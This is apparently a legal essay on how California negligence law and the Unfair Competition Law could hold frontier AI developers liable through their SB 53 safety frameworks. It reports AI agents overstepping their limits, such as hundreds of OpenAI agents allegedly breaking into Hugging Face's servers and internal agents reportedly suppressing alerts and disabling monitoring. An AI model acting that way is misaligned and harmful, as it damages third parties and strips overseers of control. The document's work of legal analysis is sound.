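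*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes protecting developers from tort suits over customers' misuse if they meet a certified, heightened standard of care. This would give developers more certainty, but it would require new legislation, and SB 53 provides no such protection.

### How scholars would measure a developer's care

Scholars disagree about whether courts should look mainly at the people who build AI or at the systems they produce. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, argues that most approaches to AI safety focus on the technology and give too little attention to the workers who design, test and maintain it. Frameworks would be useful evidence under his approach because they record what those workers were supposed to do before a release.

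Ramakrishnan notes that Choi and another law professor, Chinmayi Sharma, have also suggested holding AI developers to a professional standard of care similar to the one for doctors. In medical malpractice cases, a doctor who follows the profession's accepted practice has usually met the standard. If courts treated AI developers the same way, the precautions common to most frameworks could become nearly decisive, contrary to *The T.J. Hooper*. This would make the law more predictable, but because there are only a handful of frontier developers, they could keep the standard low by promising little in their frameworks.

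Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Operational Agency* that courts first examine an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, then trace responsibility to the people who made the relevant choices. In the water plant case, a court would find that the model could attack industrial controls and had no filter, regardless of what the developer had promised in its framework. This approach would help a plaintiff suing a developer that had published only generalities, but the court would still have to decide how much protection was enough.

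Ramakrishnan wants courts to let a plaintiff reach the jury once she shows that a model clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence that the developer was careless. He offers several possible definitions of a malfunction. One is behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, which would cover the attack on the water plant. Another is behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions for the model.

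The second definition resembles a 1991 proposal by the legal scholar William Powers, which would let a jury infer negligence when a manufacturer violated its own specifications. Ramakrishnan likes the idea but doubts that it can be applied to AI unchanged. Powers was writing about individual items with manufacturing flaws, while a flaw in an AI model usually affects every copy.

A framework mostly describes the company's procedures, so it may not be the best record of how a developer intends its model to behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec set out those intentions and would often be more useful.

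Part of Ramakrishnan's case is the practical point that injured people may struggle to find independent experts, since many outside evaluators used to work at the leading AI companies and depend on them for access to models. Under his proposal, the injured worker could put her case to a jury without an expert to explain why a careful developer would have installed the filter. The developer could still argue to the jury that it had been careful, and the worker could respond by pointing to the promise in the developer's framework.

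## What else must an injured person prove?

A plaintiff who proves carelessness must still prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that its carelessness caused her injury, and that negligence law compensates her kind of loss. A framework that the developer violated can help establish a duty and show that the injury was foreseeable. It is much less useful for showing that following it would have prevented the injury.

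The worker at the water plant would have little trouble proving duty or loss, because the developer released the dangerous model and she suffered a physical injury. Many of the people now suing AI developers have a harder case, because they blame the developer for what a chatbot user did to himself or someone else.

### A duty to this plaintiff

California law imposes a general duty to take ordinary care not to injure others. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), a guest injured his hand on a cracked bathroom tap that his host knew about but had not mentioned. The California Supreme Court let his claim proceed and held that only clear reasons of policy justify an exception to the general duty. Casemine's *Clarifying the Duty to Protect* lists the factors courts consider, including how foreseeable and certain the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how blameworthy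 the defendant was, what burden a duty would impose, and whether insurance is available.

A framework is relevant to several of these factors. A developer that listed cyberattacks among its model's risks can hardly claim that a cyberattack was unforeseeable, and its promise to install a filter suggests that it considered the burden of doing so acceptable. But courts weigh the factors for a whole category of cases, so the wording of one company's framework is unlikely to be decisive.

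The general duty applies when the defendant created the danger. A defendant who merely failed to protect someone from a third party usually owes no duty. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), Justice Kruger set out a two-step test for such cases. A court first looks for a special relationship between the parties, or some other circumstance that creates a duty to protect. It considers the *Rowland* factors only if it finds one, and uses them to decide whether to limit the duty.

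The plaintiffs in *Brown* were athletes who sued the US Olympic Committee and others over sexual abuse by their coach. Justia's *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* explains that they lost against the committee because they had not adequately alleged a special relationship with it. The law firm Horvitz & Levy, which represented USA Taekwondo, notes that the court also disapproved five earlier decisions in which lower courts had used the *Rowland* factors as a separate source of duty even though the defendant had not created the risk.

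Plaintiffs in AI cases therefore have good reason to argue that the developer created the danger. That argument is easy to make if an agent running on the developer's model broke into a water plant, but harder if a user planned a crime on his own and only talked about it with a chatbot. Then, a public promise to alert the police might itself create a duty under the rule on undertakings in section 324A of the Restatement. A company is more likely to make such a promise in its usage rules than in an SB 53 framework, which deals with catastrophes.

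### Would the promised safeguard have worked?

The plaintiff must also show that she would probably have escaped injury if the developer had kept its promise. California juries decide whether the developer's carelessness was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Carelessness normally doesn't count as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

Suppose experts agree that the missing filter would stop 60% of attacks like the one on the water plant. Then it would more likely than not have prevented the worker's injury, so she can recover all her damages. If the filter would stop only 40% of such attacks, she will probably recover nothing, because California courts generally do not award a share of the damages for a lost chance of avoiding injury.

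A promise to run a test is harder to connect to an injury than a promise to install a safeguard. If the developer skipped an outside test, the worker must prove that the testers would have found the weakness, that the developer would have acted on their findings, and that the fix would have worked. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 75% per step, it is about 42%. Jurors rarely multiply probabilities like this, but a good defence lawyer will attack every step. Since frameworks mostly describe procedures, many broken promises will raise this problem.

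Some breaches could hardly cause an injury. A developer that reports an accident to the Office of Emergency Services a week late has violated SB 53, but the people hurt in that accident were hurt before the report was due.

### When a user or an AI agent acts in between

A developer may accept that its carelessness contributed to an injury and still argue that someone else's later act was the legal cause. In California, a third party's act generally does not relieve a careless defendant of liability if the act was reasonably foreseeable. A framework can be strong evidence that it was. If the developer wrote that criminals might use its model for cyberattacks and then left out the safeguard against them, a criminal's cyberattack is the event the developer was supposed to guard against.

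When an autonomous agent causes harm, no human has decided on the harmful act, so the developer might argue that the agent caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, bars that defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system.

AB 316 does not limit other defences. The developer can still offer evidence that its conduct did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the injury, or that another person was partly at fault. In the water plant case, it could point out that the plant had never changed the default password on its controls. But it could not escape liability by showing that no employee had told the agent to attack.

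Lawyers will probably argue about where the barred autonomy defence ends and the permitted foreseeability defence begins. "Nobody could have predicted that the agent would do this" is an argument about foreseeability, but it can amount to the autonomy defence in different words. A framework could help a judge recognise this, because the developer had to write about the risk of losing control of its models. AB 316 does not help a plaintiff prove a duty, and it does not stop a developer from blaming a human user.

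### Losses that negligence law does not cover

Negligence law compensates people for physical injury and damaged property, but usually not for purely financial loss. The leading California case, *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), arose from a four-month leak at a gas storage facility near Los Angeles. Nearby businesses lost customers and sued for the lost income, but none alleged personal injury or property damage. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in an opinion by Justice Cuéllar. The financial effects of an accident can spread through a whole economy, and the court saw no principled way to decide which businesses should be compensated.

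The court kept an exception for plaintiffs who have a special relationship with the defendant. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor was slow to finish work on a restaurant's premises. The restaurant could sue for lost business even though the contract was with its landlord, because the contractor knew that any delay would hurt that particular restaurant. A frontier developer rarely knows so precisely who will be hurt if it skips a safeguard.

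Suppose an AI agent shuts down a payment processor for two days and 10,000 shops lose an average of $500 each. Their combined loss is $5 million, but under the *Gas Leak* decision they would probably recover nothing from the developer for negligence. The payment processor would have a stronger claim if the agent had ruined its machines. If the agent had only copied or scrambled data, the parties would argue over whether that counts as property damage.

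The presumption of negligence under section 669 of the Evidence Code has much the same limit.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a real example of a developer's own agents carrying out a cyberattack on a company. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and said its AI had gained access to Hugging Face's servers.

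Hugging Face does not appear to have published a figure for its losses, which probably include the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems. As of late November 2026, neither the company nor any of its users appears to have sued OpenAI, so the only known suit over the attack is California's.

Duty would be the easiest element for Hugging Face to prove. OpenAI built the agents and chose to run them, so it created the danger, and under *Brown* Hugging Face would not need to show a special relationship.

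It is less clear which promise OpenAI broke. OpenAI's framework has to cover internal use, but California's reported allegations concern the company's general assurances about its testing. A private plaintiff would have to find a specific commitment in the version of the framework that applied in July.

The wording of a safety framework could matter a great deal. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability in a dangerous field, but promised safeguards during development only for models that reached the more serious "Critical" level. If this wording still applied in July 2026, OpenAI could argue that it had not promised safeguards for High models still in testing. Hugging Face could answer that running hundreds of agents at once was already a form of deployment.

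Before the attack, a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the group claimed OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

Causation would depend on what OpenAI had promised. If it had promised continuous monitoring, the length of the attack would help Hugging Face prove causation. Suppose a working monitor would have alerted staff after six hours, and they would have stopped the agents immediately. Hugging Face could then recover for harm done during the remaining two days or so, but not during the first six hours.

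OpenAI might reply that the agents could have defeated the monitoring anyway. In October it reported that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. But this argument would be dangerous in front of a jury, because OpenAI would come close to admitting that it ran powerful agents without a reliable way to watch them.

AB 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents chose their own target, but OpenAI could still argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News in August that the attack had felt "very weird and unprecedented". California calls it "entirely foreseeable" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

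The state has some evidence for its view. It alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack. IBTimes UK also reports that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not 80 cyberattacks, and only those OpenAI knew about before the attack are evidence that it should have expected one.

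The *Gas Leak* decision is probably the biggest obstacle. Hugging Face has a better claim than the businesses near the gas leak because the agents entered its own servers. A court would also have less reason to fear that countless others would sue. But if Hugging Face lost only money and staff time in the attack, OpenAI would argue that the loss was purely financial.

Laws against computer intrusion might suit Hugging Face better. Section 502 of California's Penal Code lets the owner of a computer system sue for losses, including the cost of checking the system for damage. But the intruder must have acted knowingly, and OpenAI would deny that anyone at the company knew what the agents were doing. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but Hugging Face would still have to prove that someone at the company knew.

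### Chatbot suits and the documents they cite

None of the reported injury suits against AI developers appears to rely on a framework published under SB 53. Plaintiffs have instead used voluntary documents and older laws. One reason is that plaintiffs filed several of the major suits, including *Raine*, before SB 53 took effect. The other is that these suits mostly concern suicide, delusions and violence by individual users, which frameworks on catastrophic risk barely cover.

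In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family uses the company's shortened safety evaluation as evidence of carelessness. Their October 2025 amended complaint also cites the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The family alleges that OpenAI loosened the rules on conversations about suicide before Adam Raine's death. Like the evidence about the evaluation, this allegation concerns breach, and it does not establish what would have happened under the earlier rules.

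OpenAI's defence focuses on causation. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes the company's answer to the suit, which blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. As the word "unauthorized" shows, developers too can use their published rules, by arguing that the user broke them.

Causation is also difficult to prove in cases of suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court distinguished people who could still control the impulse to kill themselves from those who could not. A merely careless defendant is normally responsible only if the carelessness caused a mental condition that left the person unable to resist that impulse. The chat records may therefore matter more than any policy document, because they show how Adam's state of mind changed.

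*Raine* is one of twelve cases against OpenAI that a San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026. The request for coordination described eight of them, five involving deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In four, the plaintiffs argue negligence per se based on the California crime of deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one of those four also relies on manslaughter.

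A law against encouraging suicide fits these deaths much better than SB 53 does. Lawmakers plainly meant it to prevent suicides, so the plaintiffs avoid a dispute about whether a rule against mass disasters protects one person. But they still have to prove that a company committed the crime, which requires deliberate encouragement.

Published documents can also help connect a parent company to the alleged carelessness. Jacob Irwin, a Wisconsin man who sued over his own use of ChatGPT, cites the Model Spec in the complaint published by Tech Justice Law (2025) as evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit parent was responsible for the safety mission.

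Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for negligent undertaking, the theory in section 324A of the Restatement. It also lists a negligence claim under the "Cal. Business Code". That label alone does not link the claim to SB 53, because the Business and Professions Code contains not only SB 53 but also the companion chatbot law and the licensing rules for doctors and psychologists.

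Courts have so far said little about duty or causation in these cases. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes several unresolved questions in the coordinated cases, including whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a software-based service. The answer could decide the product liability claims, but it matters less for ordinary negligence, which also applies to services.

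The most relevant early ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case against another chatbot company. In May 2025, a federal judge let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed. The case settled before the judge ruled on their merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

A ruling in April 2026 touched on causation in passing. Stein-Erik Soelberg had killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, and both estates sued OpenAI. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside the state suit over his mother's death. The judge reasoned that what caused the murder and what caused the suicide were not necessarily the same question, but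 he did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for either.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most directly test how far a developer's duty extends. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint described in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI closed the account without telling the police, and she opened another.

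Families filed seven suits in April, and people present at the shooting filed thirty more on 2 September. In NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended contacting the police and that public relations officials overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part. By November there were 41 suits, including ones by the provincial government and the school district.

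The most important policy in these suits is OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and that this account did not meet its threshold. If the plaintiffs can prove that OpenAI's reviewers disagreed, they will have good evidence that the company knew of the danger, but they must still establish that it had a legal duty to act on that knowledge.

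British Columbia also cites the Model Spec and OpenAI's privacy policy, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. The province criticises the Model Spec's instruction to "assume best intentions" and points out that OpenAI added a clear rule against violence only in December 2025. OpenAI says it stayed silent partly to protect the user's privacy. In response, the province cites the privacy policy, which allowed the company to give personal data to the authorities. This is useful evidence that reporting would not have been a heavy burden, but the policy did not promise that OpenAI would call the police.

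An SB 53 framework would probably add little here, because the shooting falls outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk. It killed and injured fewer than 50 people, and a human carried it out with guns.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a duty similar to a psychotherapist's. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients threaten. Stacey says that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI responded on 18 November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games.

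Another weakness in the comparison is that California now holds therapists liable for failing to protect others only when the patient made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI says that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. If so, even a therapist might not have had a duty to protect these victims. The plaintiffs' other argument, that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent thoughts, may be stronger under *Brown* because it accuses OpenAI of adding to the danger.

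Causation is also difficult to prove. The plaintiffs have to show that a report in June 2025 would have led the Canadian police to take a step, such as removing the guns, that would have prevented the shooting in February 2026. OpenAI argues that much of the evidence on this is in British Columbia and outside a California court's subpoena power, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

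California negligence law clearly covers the kind of losses the families suffered. The province is in a weaker position because it wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and a replacement school, and OpenAI could argue under the *Gas Leak* decision that these are purely financial losses.

No court has ruled on duty or causation in the Tumbler Ridge suits. On 17 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is due to hear OpenAI's motion to have the cases heard in British Columbia instead. According to McIntyre, the plaintiffs argue that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could leave some families with little more than funeral costs.

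## Can private plaintiffs use a breach of SB 53 under California's Unfair Competition Law?

A private plaintiff can probably use a breach of SB 53 under the UCL, but only if the breach cost that plaintiff money or property, and most breaches will not cause anyone much provable loss. Even when a plaintiff can sue, the court cannot award damages under the UCL. Negligence law differs on both points, since it provides damages to injured people but mostly does not cover purely financial loss.

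A UCL suit can rest on any of three branches: unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices. The fraudulent branch covers practices that mislead the public and overlaps with false advertising law. A plaintiff who only wants to show that a developer violated its framework would use the unlawful branch, and could add the unfair branch if the framework is too vague to violate.

### Borrowing another law

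Under the unlawful branch, the plaintiff asks the court to treat a violation of another law as unfair competition, which lawyers call borrowing. A plaintiff can borrow almost any law, whether federal, state or local, civil or criminal.

The plaintiff does not need a right to sue under the borrowed law. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a company sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to children, a crime under a section of California's Penal Code that gave private companies no right to sue. The California Supreme Court still let the UCL claim go ahead. It reasoned that the company was enforcing the UCL, and that the supermarket had to show that lawmakers had barred such suits rather than merely failed to authorize them. The court also relied on section 17205 of the Business and Professions Code, which makes the UCL's remedies additional to those in other laws unless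 a law expressly provides otherwise.

*Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) is probably the most useful precedent for SB 53. The California Supreme Court let customers sue under the UCL over fee increases allegedly made without the notice that the federal Truth in Savings Act requires, even though Congress had repealed the provision that let customers sue under the act itself. The court rejected the bank's argument that this was the same suit under another name, because Congress had left in place state laws consistent with the act, including the UCL. It added that a UCL plaintiff uses the borrowed statute only to show what is unlawful, and gets the UCL's own, more limited remedies.

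Someone suing over a breach of SB 53 has at least as good an argument as the customers in *Rose*. California lawmakers did not repeal a private right to sue over a broken framework, as Congress had repealed the private right in *Rose*, because they never created one. They also preserved rights and remedies under existing law, much as Congress had preserved state law. The developer's objection that a claim based on a 2026 statute cannot be an "existing" remedy looks weak after *Rose*, since the remedy comes from the UCL and SB 53 supplies only the violation.

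### Where borrowing stops

The rule has an exception for insurance. *Moradi-Shalal* held that private parties cannot sue under the statute that bans unfair handling of insurance claims, and plaintiffs soon tried to base UCL claims on violations of it instead. In *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), decided on the same day as *Rose*, the California Supreme Court confirmed that a violation of that statute alone cannot support a UCL claim. Yanting Zhang had accused her insurer of handling a fire claim badly and of falsely advertising that it would pay covered claims promptly and in full. The court let her UCL claim proceed because false advertising was unlawful independently of the claims-handling statute.

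A developer would argue that SB 53 should be treated like the insurance statute, because public officials enforce both and neither lets injured members of the public sue. But the same was true of the ban on selling cigarettes to children, which the court allowed a plaintiff to borrow.

The insurance cases also have an unusual history that SB 53 lacks. California courts had allowed direct suits against insurers for nine years before the court ended them in *Moradi-Shalal*, partly because it feared more litigation and higher premiums. Letting plaintiffs borrow the insurance statute under the Unfair Competition Law would have revived the suits the court had just abolished. Courts have not generally extended the insurance exception to every statute with a public enforcer.

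The California Supreme Court set another limit in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999). It held that a plaintiff cannot use the UCL against conduct that lawmakers have permitted, or where they have considered a situation and decided that nobody should be able to sue. Lawmakers have to create this exception, known as a safe harbour, and their silence does not count as permission.

SB 53 contains no safe harbour for breaking a framework, because it penalises doing so. The exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith is a better candidate. If a developer's false statement qualifies, the developer has not violated that part of SB 53, so the plaintiff has no violation of it to borrow for a UCL claim. A court might also treat the exception as a safe harbour against a claim that the same statement was unfair. Given the savings clause, the developer would still have to explain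 why a rule written for SB 53's own penalties should narrow the UCL.

No court appears to have decided whether a plaintiff can base an Unfair Competition Law claim on a breach of SB 53. Under existing cases, a court is more likely than not to allow it, because SB 53's wording about the attorney general applies to the penalty, and lawmakers left out the kind of express bar they had written into the Consumer Privacy Act.

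### When the framework is too vague to break

Suppose a developer promises "appropriate safeguards" against cyber misuse and then releases a powerful model with almost none. The developer may not have violated its framework, but a plaintiff could still argue that the release was unfair, because the unfair branch does not require a violation of another law.

Courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair to consumers. In *Cel-Tech*, the California Supreme Court defined unfairness only for suits between competitors, where the conduct has to threaten competition or violate the policy of antitrust law. California's lower courts have since used three tests in consumer cases, and the supreme court has not chosen between them:

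- whether the harm to the victims outweighs the usefulness of the practice;
- whether the practice violates a public policy that is "tethered" to a specific constitutional, statutory or regulatory provision;
- whether it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

The developer with the vague framework would have its weakest defense under the balancing test if safeguards took little time or money. If it saved two weeks by releasing the model without them, a judge could easily find that reducing the risk of a serious cyberattack would have justified the delay. People whose systems an AI agent attacked might also be able to use the third test, since they could hardly have avoided harm from a product they had never used. But the developer could object that they were not its consumers.

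The outcome under the tethering test is harder to predict. The plaintiff would argue that SB 53 establishes a public policy of managing catastrophic risk. The developer would answer that the act's policy is to require disclosure, because lawmakers left the choice of safeguards to developers. Both descriptions are fair, and a court could reasonably require more than a general appeal to safety before holding a practice unfair.

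### Lost money or property

When the California Supreme Court decided *Stop Youth Addiction*, almost anyone could bring a UCL suit on behalf of the public. Some lawyers exploited this by suing small businesses over trivial violations and demanding settlements. In November 2004, voters approved Proposition 64, which limits private UCL suits to people who have suffered an "injury in fact" and lost money or property because of the unfair competition. The plaintiff in *Stop Youth Addiction* would probably fail this test today unless it could show a loss of its own.

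The loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), shoppers had bought locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts or were partly assembled abroad. The locks worked, but the shoppers said they would not have bought them without the label. The California Supreme Court held that this was a sufficient loss because they had spent money they would otherwise have kept. Its other examples of economic injury included paying too much, losing value in property, and having to spend money on an otherwise unnecessary transaction.

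The last example applies to a company that hires investigators after an AI agent breaks into its servers, because the company has spent money it would not otherwise have needed to spend. If the attack happened because the developer broke its framework, the company can probably show both a loss and its cause. The loss is purely financial, which is a problem for the company under the *Gas Leak* decision but does not prevent standing under the UCL.

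Private plaintiffs can sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property, and fear of a future catastrophe doesn't qualify. Someone who is understandably alarmed to read that a developer skipped a biological weapons test therefore has no claim. This excludes most members of the public in the cases SB 53 is about, where a developer has broken a rule but nothing has yet gone wrong.

Organisations can also meet the requirement with staff time they diverted to respond to unfair competition that threatens their existing mission. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that such time can count as lost money or property. The plaintiff was a doctors' association that opposed an insurer's policy of discouraging doctors from referring patients outside its network. Its staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising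 doctors about it. Time spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it does not count.

Federal courts are stricter about standing than California courts. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose something it dislikes. A nonprofit that bases its standing on diverted resources therefore has a good reason to sue in a California state court.

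### What a private plaintiff can win

A judge rather than a jury decides a UCL claim. A private plaintiff who wins can get an injunction or restitution but not damages, and only public officials can seek civil penalties. A plaintiff who wins an important public benefit may also recover legal fees under a separate California statute, which often makes these suits affordable.

Restitution covers only money or property that the defendant took from the plaintiff, or in which the plaintiff has an ownership interest. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a company alleged that it had lost a commission of more than $30 million because a rival supplier bribed officials to win a military contract. The California Supreme Court refused restitution because the rival had never held the company's money.

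A company that pays $500,000 to investigate an AI agent's attack could have standing and prove a violation, yet recover none of its costs under the UCL, because the money went to the investigators and not to the developer. The company could still ask for an injunction, because *Kwikset* allows a plaintiff to have standing without being entitled to restitution.

Customers are better placed to recover money because they paid the developer. Suppose 100,000 people pay $20 a month for a year, and an expert persuades the judge that the missing safeguards made the service worth 10% less. Each customer would get back $24, for a total of $2.4 million. The 10% would be hard to prove if the service worked normally and the missing safeguards mainly protected people other than customers.

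The injunction is the more valuable remedy for a plaintiff who cares about safety. A judge could order the developer to run a promised test, or to withdraw a model until the developer has run it. The plaintiff would have to show that the violation is continuing or likely to happen again, so a developer that quickly ran the test could argue that an order was unnecessary.

An order to "comply with the framework" would achieve little, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework and so delete the promise it broke. A plaintiff would do better to ask for an order that names the test the developer must run, although the developer would then argue that the judge was imposing a requirement that lawmakers had left to the company.

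### Testing the rules on GPT-5.3-Codex

Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework promised. According to the group, the framework said that a model rated High for cybersecurity, as this one was, would have additional safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developer intends.

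OpenAI replied that its framework required the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue goals independently over long periods. It said its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. In a UCL suit, the judge would therefore first have to decide what OpenAI had promised, much as in a contract dispute, and then whether OpenAI broke that promise.

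Ambiguity in its framework probably helps OpenAI. SB 53 penalises a failure to comply with the framework, and a judge may hesitate to find one if the company followed a plausible reading of its own text. But OpenAI wrote the document and could have clarified it before the release, so a judge might be unsympathetic if the company identified the ambiguity only when the safeguards became inconvenient.

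Assume that the Midas Project is right about the framework. It is still hard to find anyone who lost money:

| Possible plaintiff | Loss it could claim | Main difficulty | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paying customer | Part of the subscription price | The model may have worked as expected | Partial refund, injunction |
| The victim of a cyberattack by the model | The cost of repairs and investigation | Linking an attack to the missing safeguards | Injunction |
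| A competing developer | Sales lost to a rival that spent less on safety | Proving why customers switched | Injunction |
| A watchdog group | Staff time diverted from other work | Investigating AI companies may be its ordinary work | Injunction |

The customer's claim depends on what the customer was paying for. A programmer who bought a coding tool that worked well would struggle to show an overpayment. A bank that bought access to use on sensitive systems could argue more persuasively that safeguards against misbehaviour were part of what it paid for.

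The competitor's claim may be more promising than it looks. In *Law Offices of Mathew Higbee v. Expungement Assistance Services* (2013), a California appeals court let a lawyer sue a company he accused of practising law without a licence. He had never dealt with the company, but he said it had taken business from him and forced him to spend more on advertising. A frontier developer that spent months testing its model could make a similar argument against a rival that broke its own framework to release first. Developers may be reluctant to sue, however, because a judge could then closely examine the industry's frameworks, including their own.

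The Midas Project itself could cite the Aetna decision. Its staff evidently spent time on the allegation, but an organisation that exists to watch AI companies does not obviously divert resources when it investigates one. It would need to show that its staff put aside planned work to deal with the effects of the release, and that they did not spend that time preparing for a lawsuit.

### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

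On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits brought a far more ambitious UCL suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund; Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI.

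The plaintiffs want the court to bar the developers from developing or deploying more capable AI systems and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026) adds that "more capable" is measured against each company's most advanced system on the day of filing.

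The plaintiffs' case rests on the unlawful and unfair branches of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Hetzscholdt. In their opening allegations, they quote warnings by the companies' leaders. They cite a Google DeepMind paper on risks that could "permanently destroy humanity" and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. They also list attacks and other unauthorised acts by AI agents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

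The plaintiffs do not accuse any developer of breaking its framework in these opening allegations, and press accounts of the suit do not mention such a claim. SB 53 may still play a part, because Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of violating California's public policy of promoting the safe development of frontier AI. That sounds very much like a reference to SB 53, although he does not name the act. The plaintiffs also rely on public policies against public nuisances and unauthorised access to computers.

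If the first policy does come from SB 53, the nonprofits are using the act quite differently from a plaintiff who borrows a breach of it. They would not have to find a broken promise in each company's framework or show which version applied. But they would have to persuade a judge that a law about publishing and following safety plans supports an order to stop building better models. Such an order would go far beyond the act's text. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, so lawmakers evidently expected new models.

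For standing, the nonprofits use the theory from the Aetna decision. According to Scripps News, they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to address the threat of acute harm from each company's advancing models. The theory is plausible, but its strength may differ between the plaintiffs. Heat Initiative can easily show that its established work lay elsewhere, but it must then explain how cyberattacks by AI agents threaten its mission of protecting children. For the Alliance for Secure AI, the harder task is showing that it diverted resources, because responding to dangerous AI is already its job.

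The plaintiffs also need to connect their costs to each developer. Spending 300 hours responding to attacks by OpenAI's agents would not give a group standing against Meta. General work on AI risk might be hard to divide among five companies.

Even if a plaintiff has standing, a court may well refuse to grant an injunction. California courts can decline to issue a UCL injunction when it would involve them in complex policy better left to lawmakers or a specialised agency. A California appeals court did this in *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a suit over minimum nursing hours, because a state agency was better equipped to decide whether nursing homes complied. A freeze on AI development would be far harder to supervise. The judge would have to decide whether a model that writes better code but performs worse at chemistry is "more capable", and keep making such decisions for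 five companies as their technology changed.

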